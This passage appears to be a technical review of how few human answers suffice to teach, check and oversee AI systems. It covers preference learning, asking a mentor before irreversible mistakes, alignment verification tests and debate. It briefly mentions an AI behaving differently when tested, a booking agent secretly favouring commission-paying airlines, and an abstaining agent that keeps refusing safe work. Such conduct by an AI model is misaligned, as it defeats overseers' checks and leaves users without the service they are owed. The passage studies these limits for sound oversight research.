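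The most realistic stand-in was a reward model that Google DeepMind had trained on real human choices. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used it to train a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. Gemma generated 16 responses to each prompt. A group of 100 small networks predicted which response would win in each possible pair, and the system sent the reward model the pair on which their predictions varied most. For example, when a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the system selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral." instead of the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

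With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched standard RLHF with 200,000. The standard version collected all its comparisons from the original model, while the new one kept updating the model as comparisons came in, so the tenfold saving comes partly from the updates. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version with updates and random pairs, which did worse than the full method, but they don't report how many comparisons were saved by the selection of pairs alone. They extrapolate that the saving would be a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

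Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did compare chosen pairs of answers with random pairs. Thirty language models answered each prompt, the researchers used various methods to choose two of the answers, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers then used these judgments to fine-tune a model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

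| How the method chose pairs | Fine-tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be strong | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model against a small one, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs of answers with a large gap in quality worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Asking about the most uncertain pairs, as the theory of identifying preferences would recommend, did worse than choosing pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a pair with a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one gives a better training signal than a pair that is hard to rank.

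Fine-tuning worked best in the last row of the table, where nobody judged the pairs and the method assumed that the larger model's answer was better. A learner that can predict a person's answer before asking learns almost nothing about that person from the answer. So the fine-tuned models probably improved in ways that nearly everyone would agree on, and the reduction in labels is weak evidence about how many it takes to learn what a particular person wants.

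The reward models are better evidence on that question, because they have to predict the judgements themselves. The pairs that nobody judged improved the reward models least. Choosing pairs also saved much less, since it took about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set of random ones, a third fewer.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no saving in labels. The researchers fine-tuned four models with up to seven billion parameters and used several automated judges. Their method chose the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated gap in quality. With the same number of labels, it was no better than random selection at producing responses that the judges preferred, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was avoiding the severe loss of general abilities that the weakest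 model suffered in some runs with random selection.

Both Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues looked for large gaps in quality, but only Melikidze and colleagues found a benefit, probably because of where the responses came from. They chose among answers from 30 models of very different sizes, while Oh and colleagues chose among several answers from the model they were training. Those answers were probably much more alike, which left few large gaps to find.

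## How often must an agent ask when mistakes cannot be undone?

A limit of 80 corrections is useful only if 80 mistakes are tolerable. If an agent's first mistake is to wipe a company's only copy of a database, it learns the user's rule too late. An agent that could do irreversible harm has to recognise when it needs to ask, and ask before it acts.

Trial and error can't replace asking when mistakes can't be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two possible worlds. In the first, the agent earns a reward at every step as long as it takes action A, but taking action B once permanently ends all reward. In the second, the two actions are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, whichever action it tries first will permanently end its reward in one of them. It could avoid this by asking someone who knows which world it is in, and one answer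 would be enough.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that it periodically restarts. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for periodic restarts eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Asking instead of guessing

The strictest approach is to forbid mistakes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that must never give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know", after which it learns the right answer. An adversary picks the cases, and the measure of difficulty is how often the learner has to say "I don't know".

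For any finite class C, the learner can ask whenever the remaining candidates disagree about the current case. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so |C| − 1 questions are enough. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 customers, there are 380 ways to assign these two roles, so the learner needs at most 379 questions.

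A learner that may guess needs far fewer answers. If it uses the halving algorithm, which guesses whatever most of the remaining candidates predict, it makes at most eight mistakes. A learner that never guesses has to ask even when 379 candidates make the same prediction and only one differs, and the answer may eliminate only that one.

An agent can need exponentially more questions if it may ask only about commands that come up in its work, rather than test cases it makes up. With its own test cases, it needs only 20 questions to learn which of 20 safeguards a user requires. Without them, an adversary can pick commands that each have a different set of ten safeguards. There are 184,756 such sets, and any of them could be exactly the user's list, so the agent has to ask about every one, even if the answer is always no. Li and colleagues report an exponential lower bound for rules of this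 kind.

They also note that a learner can keep its mistakes to at most 21 by answering "forbidden" whenever it is unsure. All its mistakes are then unnecessary refusals, which a user can usually forgive. So an agent can avoid many questions if it can ask about hypothetical cases or safely refuse. A surgical robot in the middle of an operation may be unable to do either.

### An agent with a mentor

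In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent can ask a mentor for a demonstration at any step, and it may take small risks when it acts alone. The payoff for each step is the chance that the step doesn't cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe.

Multiplying the payoffs makes small risks matter. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, and less than a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

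The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance. As the number of steps *T* grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks must approach zero. This is much stricter than ordinary online learning, which only requires the average loss per step to approach zero. However, the agent is compared only with its mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless.

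The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people only find out whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If the agent is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor would do in situation *x′*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance with the right action by at most

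*L* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖,

where *L* is a constant and the second factor is the distance between the two situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The two probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the assumption would hold only with a description that placed the two spots far apart.

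### Why asking less and less can be fatal

Local generalisation alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In their proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. They divide the range into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the safe action is chosen independently for each section. The danger is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can switch at an edge without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

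Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. With 10,000 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of them and can only guess there. Each wrong guess has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections can be neither too small nor too large. With only 1,000, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, each wrong guess would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. As long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent will fail for some number of sections in between, even if it knows *L* and all the situations in advance.

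### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

The proof works only if the mentor's policy could be any of a hugely varied collection. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it knows a more limited class that contains the mentor's policy. A class with finite Littlestone dimension is limited enough. A class with finite VC dimension is too, provided that the situations the agent faces aren't too concentrated in a few places. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which the class can produce every combination of actions.

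Their algorithm combines two methods:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random according to the weights. It also asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the wrong answer.
2. Before it follows the chosen policy, the agent looks for the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks again.

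The first method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how dangerous each one can be. Over *T* steps, if situations vary along *n* dimensions, the number of questions is of order *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) and the regret is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent in one dimension makes about 100 mistakes over a million steps, each with a risk of at most one in 10,000, so the total risk is at most about 1%.

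The 2025 paper improves the first method, lowering the number of questions to order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). The table compares the two results over a million steps, with *L* = 1 and the same simplifications.

| Result | Dimensions | Steps on which the agent asks | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| First algorithm | 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 2025 version | 1 | 3% | 3% |
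| 2025 version | 10 | 53% | 53% |

The proofs guarantee these limits, and an agent might do better in practice. But in ten dimensions the guarantee is almost useless, since the agent asks on most steps and may still be more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. The logarithmic factor, which is about 14 for a million steps, would push the added risk above 100%. To ask on only 10% of steps in ten dimensions, the agent would need 10⁴² steps under the first bound and 10²² under the second.

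The agent must have asked about something similar to almost every situation it might meet. If it needs an answer for every interval of 0.1, ten answers cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask about familiar situations. For a coding agent, these might come from years of engineers' logs.

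### Actions with lasting consequences

In the first model, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent meets. This can hide serious mistakes. If an agent has already lost its user's savings, comparing it with what the mentor would do with an empty account leaves out the loss.

The 2025 paper therefore compares two runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. The agent's actions affect which situations it faces later, some of them irreversibly. It must avoid disasters and also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm can do this with the same number of questions. Over a million steps in one dimension, it loses about 3% of the maximum reward, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that the agent could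 eventually ask about all of them.

The algorithm doesn't have to change, because it never receives the payoffs and so behaves the same way however catastrophe is defined. Its guarantee therefore covers every definition that satisfies local generalisation, including ending up somewhere the mentor probably wouldn't have gone. An agent that avoids this kind of catastrophe stays close to the mentor's path and earns rewards close to the mentor's.

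### Candidate models instead of distances

In two older approaches, the agent starts with a list of candidate models instead of a measure of similarity, and asks when the plausible models disagree.

In Kosoy's version, each candidate describes both the world and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. The agent picks a candidate at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that candidate were true. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every candidate the agent still considers plausible. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act.

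Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, this one can greatly outperform its advisor. The advisor can even act almost at random, as long as they avoid the traps. The upper limit on how many times the agent hands over control grows only as the fourth root of the time horizon, which would be about 32 times for a horizon of a million steps. But the limit also grows with the number of candidates *N*, roughly as *N*^1.5. With 1,000 candidates, this factor raises the limit from 32 to a million, so the agent could hand over control at every step without exceeding it.

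Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an agent that only tries to imitate a person, called the demonstrator. The demonstrator may act partly at random, and the agent can never start over. The agent keeps a shortlist of the most probable models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist assigns to it. Suppose the shortlist has two models, and one gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, while the other gives them 50% each. The agent takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

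As the models come to agree, the agent asks less often. Cohen and colleagues bound the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, which implies that the expected number of questions in *T* steps grows at most as *T*^(2/3). The bound depends heavily on the probability the agent initially gave the true model. If that probability was 1%, there are two actions, and the agent sets its shortlist so that the true model has at most a 10% chance of ever dropping off, the bound still allows the agent to ask at each of its first 4.8 trillion steps.

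Their main safety result is that events the demonstrator would almost never cause stay unlikely when the agent is in charge. This guarantee is also weak, because with the same figures it limits an event's probability, even for a single step, only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below about e^(−16,900).

The agent did much better in a simulation. Cohen and colleagues had it choose restaurants on behalf of a travel adviser with three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 candidate models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times and never lost a client. That is 1.5% of all steps, but no client needed a recommendation on five-eighths of them. When a client did need one, the agent asked about 4% of the time.

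### How bad can the list of candidates be?

Paul Christiano discussed the result with Cohen and gave an example in which an agent of this kind has to ask very often. Suppose there are *N* candidate models and *N* dangerous decisions, and on each decision one model disagrees with all the others. The dissenting model is right on only one of these decisions, where following any other model would cause a catastrophe. The agent can't tell which decision that is, so it may have to ask every time.

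The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to *N*, as it did for the rule with a single exception. For a detailed model of a person, *N* could be enormous. If the true model takes 100 more bits to describe than a harmful imitation, the agent could consider 2¹⁰⁰ harmful models at least as likely as the true one.

Cohen replied that most wrong models would make mistakes early, so each answer would eliminate many of them. Christiano doubted this would work for models that imitate the person perfectly until a mistake would do the most harm. Cohen's argument seems reasonable for models that are wrong by accident, but it doesn't rule out Christiano's case, and neither had a proof that settled the matter.

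The agent could ask fewer questions if it knew an upper limit *m* on the total probability of the harmful models. It could then follow the majority without asking whenever the majority led by more than *m*, since the harmful models couldn't account for such a lead. If the person's choices are predictable and the true model has probability *w*, the agent would ask roughly log(1/*m*) + *m*/*w* questions. This is manageable if *m* is 1,000 times *w*, but not if it is 2¹⁰⁰ times *w*. The method also assumes that the harmless models are safe to follow, and nobody knows how to estimate *m* or *w* for a real system.

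Christiano also asked how many questions an agent needs if its chance of causing a catastrophe may be at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's. He suggested that the number must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, and Cohen doubted that any method could do better. If they are right, reducing the permitted excess risk from 10% to 1% requires at least ten times as many questions.

### What the agent has to know in advance

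The table compares what each approach takes for granted, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Approach | What the agent needs at the start | Limit on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A class that contains the target | \|C\| − 1 for a finite class |
| Plaut and colleagues | A limited class that contains the mentor's policy, and a reliable measure of similarity | *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) |
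| Kosoy | *N* models, one of them true, and an advisor who avoids traps | *N*^1.5 times the fourth root of the horizon |
| Cohen and colleagues | A list that contains the true model, and an estimate of its initial probability *w* | *T*^(2/3) / *w*^(4/3) |

All four approaches assume that the truth is among the candidates. If it isn't, the remaining candidates can all agree on a disastrous action, and the agent won't ask. A very large class of candidates makes this less likely but usually raises the number of questions.

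A measure of similarity may be easier to obtain than a list of models with sensible probabilities, but it has to be accurate where it matters. For a coding agent, a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from a command that deletes the whole project. The two would be nearly identical under a measure based on their text. The agent needs a measure based on what the commands do, so it has to predict an action's consequences before it can tell whether it needs help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem.

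### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable when the agent needs one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets the agent abstain instead of asking. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy or does nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but earns no reward. The policy works well in the most familiar situation. Elsewhere, following it can earn at most 1 per step but lose any amount, although similar situations lead to similar results.

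The agent defines a trusted region around the familiar situation and divides it into small cells. It follows the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there, and then it abstains in that cell permanently. It always abstains outside the region. If situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per step, compared with always making the better choice, approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

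Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent needs some caution, because one that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution is not enough if every situation is very unfamiliar. The agent then has no safe way to find out whether the policy would work, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss approaches zero.

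This agent still learns from its own mistakes inside the trusted region, so the method is suitable only if those mistakes are tolerable. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, or about 14 for a million steps, and the worst loss inside the region grows with that radius. Outside the region, the agent never finds out what would have happened if it had acted, so however long it runs, it will keep turning down work that a mentor could have told it was safe.

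## Does checking a trained system take fewer answers than teaching it?

So far, the system has asked the questions and the overseer has answered them. After training, they can swap roles, with the overseer asking and the system answering. Getting the system's answers takes almost no effort, so the human work is writing the questions, working out the right answers and grading.

Checking an agent can take far fewer questions than teaching it, because the overseer already knows the rule. Suppose the overseer requires three of 1,000 possible safeguards. The agent may need 33 questions to find out which three, but the overseer can check the result with four. The agent should run a command that has only those three safeguards and refuse three other commands that each lack just one of them. If it gets all four right, it has learned the right list, provided that its rule is a list of required safeguards.

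The teaching dimension is the number of cases needed to rule out every other candidate, as these four do. If an agent may have a hidden exception, no small set of cases is enough, and checking that it has none can take as many cases as teaching the rule.

Checking can take far fewer answers than teaching if a small error rate is acceptable. By the formula for random checks, a rule that is wrong on more than 1% of cases has less than a 1% chance of passing 461 checks, however complicated it is. But if any rule on 20 attributes is possible and all combinations are equally common, a learner needs the verdicts on about 98% of the combinations to reach a 1% error rate, because it can only guess the rest.

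### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a short set of questions that could show whether any given robot acts on a person's values. They call a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function, and aligned to within ε if, from every state, its policy earns at most ε less reward than an optimal one.

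They assume the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that maximises its long-run reward under some reward function. They also assume that the robot's rewards and the person's are weighted sums of the same *k* features, such as the price of a trip and the number of changes.

The robot can behave optimally even if its weights differ from the person's. Suppose changing planes saves $20 on some trips and $300 on others, and the traveller would pay up to $100 to avoid a change. A robot with a weight of $50 or $250 would make the same bookings. The *aligned reward set* contains every reward function that leads only to behaviour the person considers optimal. A reward of zero everywhere isn't in the set, because it makes every policy optimal, including the worst.

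To check whether a robot's weights *w′* belong to the set, take any state *s*, an action *a* that is best for the person and an action *b* that isn't. Let Φ(*s*, *a*) be the expected total of each feature if the robot takes *a* and then follows the person's best policy, with later steps counting for less. The robot is aligned if

*w′* · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) > 0

for every such combination. Many of these inequalities follow from the others, and software can remove them. For the trips above, only two are left: the agent must value avoiding a change at more than $20 and less than $300.

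The number of questions depends on what the robot can report.

| What the overseer asks for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most *k* |
| Its expected long-run reward from chosen states and actions | At most *k*(*m* + 1), if an action can lead to at most *m* states |
| Its preference between two courses of behaviour | Enough comparisons to imply all the inequalities |
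| Its action in chosen states | No finite number is enough for certainty |

Asking for the weights counts as one question, but the answer contains *k* numbers. Checking by comparisons can also take very few questions. On a simulated island, a robot earned 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for each ordinary square it crossed and 50 for each water square. Two comparisons were enough to certify any rational robot. It had to prefer reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and prefer ordinary squares to water.

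### Who writes the answer key?

To write this kind of test, the overseer has to know their own weights, and most people can't state them. Brown and colleagues therefore also built tests from comparisons, in a driving simulation. Software standing in for a person compared pairs of manoeuvres, and an algorithm used those choices to estimate the weights. The algorithm then dropped redundant or nearly tied comparisons, and the rest became the test.

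One test with perfect accuracy had only six questions, which the algorithm selected from 100 comparisons. Checking one system this way would take 100 answers from a real person, hardly fewer than teaching it would take. Checking later systems would take fewer human answers, because each system only has to answer the six questions and software can do the grading.

The researchers also tried this with their own preferences, and the best accuracy was 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since they had aimed for a sample in which about half the reward functions were aligned. They judged whether each reward function was aligned by looking at only one trajectory from it, so the 72% is uncertain.

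### A test in two environments

An overseer who can build artificial environments needs only two to check a robot's values, however many states there are. The rewards are rescaled so that the person's worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst.

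Suppose a state scores 0.6 and the overseer tolerates an error of 0.05. The robot should stay in the environment where α is 0.55 and gamble in the one where α is 0.65. A robot that does both must give the state a value between 0.55 and 0.65. Both environments offer a gamble suited to each state, so together they test every state at once. Brown and colleagues prove that a robot that passes is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions and their consequences differ. The proof rescales the robot's rewards too, so it doesn't cover a robot that values all states equally, which could pass by luck.

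Each environment counts as one query, but the robot answers with a whole policy. With 1,000 states, it makes 1,996 decisions across the two environments. Amin and colleagues' binary search needed four demonstrations, or 4,000 human decisions, to learn 1,000 values with similar accuracy. To make the error 100 times smaller, the search would need ten demonstrations, while the test would still need only two environments.

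Grading is trivial because the right answer is always "stay" in one environment and always "gamble" in the other. But the overseer must know the score of every state to set the gambles, and the count of two doesn't include those 1,000 scores.

### What the short tests take for granted

Questions about actions can't certify exact alignment because a robot may act partly at random. A robot that takes a wrong action once in a million decisions has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 questions, and no finite number of questions brings that chance to zero.

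Such questions can still catch most misaligned robots. In simulated grids, Brown and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which states to ask about. The most accurate method asked about states along a few highly informative routes, and it only occasionally passed a misaligned robot. Another method asked about every state where the choice of action matters a lot. It took more questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complicated.

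The short exact tests work because a rational robot's *k* weights determine what it does everywhere, so a few answers reveal its behaviour in situations outside the test. But if the robot might follow the right weights in all situations but one, the overseer must test every case.

The assumption of shared features can also fail. Suppose a booking agent favours airlines that pay its developer a commission. If both trips in every test question pay the same commission, the agent answers them all correctly. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as necessary, and that some robots can detect when they lack a feature that would explain a person's choices. Such detection helps if the robot lacks a feature the person cares about, but not if the robot responds to one the person never thought of.

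Most of these tests also require the robot to report its own values truthfully. More generally, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that passing a finite behavioural test doesn't establish that a system is aligned if the system can behave differently when someone is testing it.

Inspecting the system instead of questioning it is also hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward neural network has a given alignment property on all possible inputs. For architectures that can run any program, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

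### Sampling the requirements

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give up certainty and assume nothing about how the system works. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, represents what people want as a large population of separate requirements. Each requirement has its own loss function, source of examples and limit on average loss.

For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. Hazards are rare, so a single average over both could improve while the car became more dangerous. With separate thresholds, better driving on ordinary roads can't make up for too many collisions.

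The developer trains the system on some of the requirements, and the overseer wants to know whether it also meets the others. A requirement's violation is the amount by which the system's average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The *misalignment gap* is the average squared violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

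The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw *N* fresh requirements from the population and *N* from the training set, and to test the system on *k* new examples of each. The estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

*N* = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and *k* = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is about 4.382, so *N* is 3,506 and *k* is 10. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

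A person would need about 195 hours to grade them at ten seconds each. Writing 3,506 fresh requirements at ten minutes each would take another 584 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that the agent may have the same blind spots as the system under test.

An error of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds, because the violations are squared. If a system meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold of every other requirement by 0.3, the gap is only 0.09, and the estimate could still be zero. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 70 million examples.

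The method needs several examples per requirement because small samples make violations look worse than they are. Suppose the loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the threshold is 0.5. The true violation is zero, but the average of ten examples often exceeds 0.5 by chance, so the squared violation measured from ten examples averages 0.0125. Testing more requirements doesn't remove this bias.

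An improved estimator reduces the bias in stages. It tests most requirements on one example, fewer on two, fewer still on four, and so on. Whenever it uses two or more examples, it compares the score from all of them with the average score of the two halves. The difference estimates how much doubling the sample reduces the bias. The number of examples is then of order

log(1/δ) / ε²

instead of log(1/δ) / ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

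However, the constant in their proof is very large. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 4.05 million examples and more than a million fresh requirements. The improved estimator uses fewer examples than the simple one only when ε is below about 0.0015, where both need around 20 billion. A more careful analysis could probably lower the constant, but for now the simple method is much better for a human overseer.

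If the overseer only wants to pass or fail the system, a much smaller test is enough. The overseer draws 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, tests each on ln 2 / (2γ²) examples, and accepts the system only if its average loss on each requirement is within that requirement's threshold. With ε and γ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, that is 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples, which take about six hours to grade. A system that exceeds more than 10% of the thresholds by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing, but a system that only just meets its requirements will probably fail by chance.

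The developer must finish the system before the overseer draws the requirements. If the developer uses the results to improve the system, the overseer must draw new requirements for the next test. Brown and colleagues can reuse a test for any robot only because they assume much more about the robot.

It isn't clear how these numbers compare with the number of answers needed for teaching. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it also meets the rest. They also have no general way to choose a population of requirements that represents what people want, and a test doesn't cover requirements that nobody included in that population.

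### Can the overseer test the assumptions?

Many low answer counts depend on an assumption about how often different cases come up, for example that all combinations of attributes are equally common. Testing that example directly with *n* yes-or-no attributes takes on the order of 2^(*n*/2) random cases. For 100 attributes that is about 10¹⁵, which is too many to be practical.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed a way around this, called *testable learning*, in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). The learner may stop without producing a rule if the cases don't seem to fit the assumed distribution, but it must produce one if the assumption holds. Any rule it produces must be nearly as accurate as the best in the class, whether or not the assumption holds.

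*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to checking. Its tester queries a system for verdicts and determines whether the system follows a certain kind of rule or differs from every such rule on more than a fraction ε of cases. The tester may abstain if the cases don't fit its assumption. The table shows how the number of queries and random cases grows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The figures for weighted totals come from a companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), which assumes that the attributes are independent and follow a bell curve.

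| Kind of rule | Assumption taken on trust | Tester may abstain | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 1/ε | 1/ε | *n*^(1/3) |
| Weighted total | Constant | At most *n*^(2/3) | *n* |
| Monotone rule | √*n* | Exponential in a power of *n* between 1/4 and 1/2 | Exponential in *n* |

For a conjunction, the option to abstain makes the result trustworthy and adds almost no queries. For a weighted total of 1,000 features, the test takes on the order of 100 queries, while a test without any assumption takes about as many as learning the rule. An overseer could use such a test to check whether an agent's verdicts follow some weighted total of the listed features.

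The rules about forbidden combinations of permissions are monotone. Checking whether an agent's rule is monotone takes few answers if the overseer trusts the assumption about the cases. Without that trust, the check takes too many answers to be feasible, even though the tester only has to notice if the assumption is wrong.

Testing the assumption can also remove an advantage of asking questions during teaching. Suppose a user's rule depends on only *k* of *n* attributes, and all combinations of attributes are equally common. A learner that can ask questions needs computing time that grows exponentially with *k* but only polynomially with *n*. If it has only random examples, some of them mislabeled, researchers believe the time must grow roughly as *n*^*k*. In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) prove that a learner that asks questions and tests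 its assumption can be at most polynomially faster than one that uses only random examples and doesn't test the assumption. If researchers are right about random examples, a learner that tests its assumption can't avoid growth of roughly this kind by asking questions.

In the proof, someone has a list of labelled cases and wants to know whether the labels follow a rule in the class or were set by coin flips. This person flips a coin for each case and keeps only the cases whose label matches the flip. They give these cases to the learner and answer the learner's questions with coin flips too.

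If the labels are coin flips, the remaining cases are still a fair sample, so the learner must produce a rule, which will do no better than chance on new cases. If the labels follow a rule, the learner must either produce an accurate rule or refuse. The outcome therefore distinguishes labels that follow a rule from random ones, even though the learner's questions received only random answers. Earlier work had shown that anyone who can make this distinction efficiently can also learn efficiently from random examples.

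The theorem concerns only computing time, so it doesn't rule out a learner that needs few answers from a person. But that learner may need an impractical amount of computation if it also has to make sure its assumption holds.

Questions do have another benefit in testable learning. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) tests only whether any rule in a limited class distinguishes the cases from the distribution the learner assumes. If the class has VC dimension *d*, on the order of *d*/ε² random cases are enough. For weighted totals of 100 attributes and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 cases instead of 10¹⁵. By adding membership queries, Bun and colleagues obtain testable learners for weighted totals and decision trees that propose only rules from the class being learned. Nobody had achieved this with random examples alone. Such learners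 are useful if a person has to read and approve the rule.

Their tests also let a verifier with few labelled examples accept help from a more powerful system that it doesn't trust. The system helps find a good rule, and the verifier can detect an attempt to pass off a bad one. Debate also relies on powerful systems that the judge can't trust, but it settles one claim at a time.

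## How few answers can settle a question too hard for the overseer?

So far we have assumed that the overseer can answer every question the learner asks. But a person who can say whether an agent should be allowed to delete a file may have no idea whether a 50,000-line change to a program is safe. Asking them about the change again doesn't help.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions too hard for the overseer. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one provided the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes.

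"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where a user should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point that the judge can settle. If both systems chose their strongest reply at every turn, the outcome also reflects the arguments they left out.

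This works only if, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think this should be tested in each setting, and they ran one small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, one system argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge favoured the right digit for 88.9% of the images, even though the dishonest system could argue for whichever wrong digit worked best. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when they were random and 85.2% of the time in debates. However, neither system could lie about a pixel, and most debates have no such guarantee.

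### Finding one wrong count among a million numbers

Suppose Alice, the first AI system, claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 2²⁰, when there are 82,025. Alice must also give the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to the total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob, the second system, points out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and tested one number, without counting any primes.

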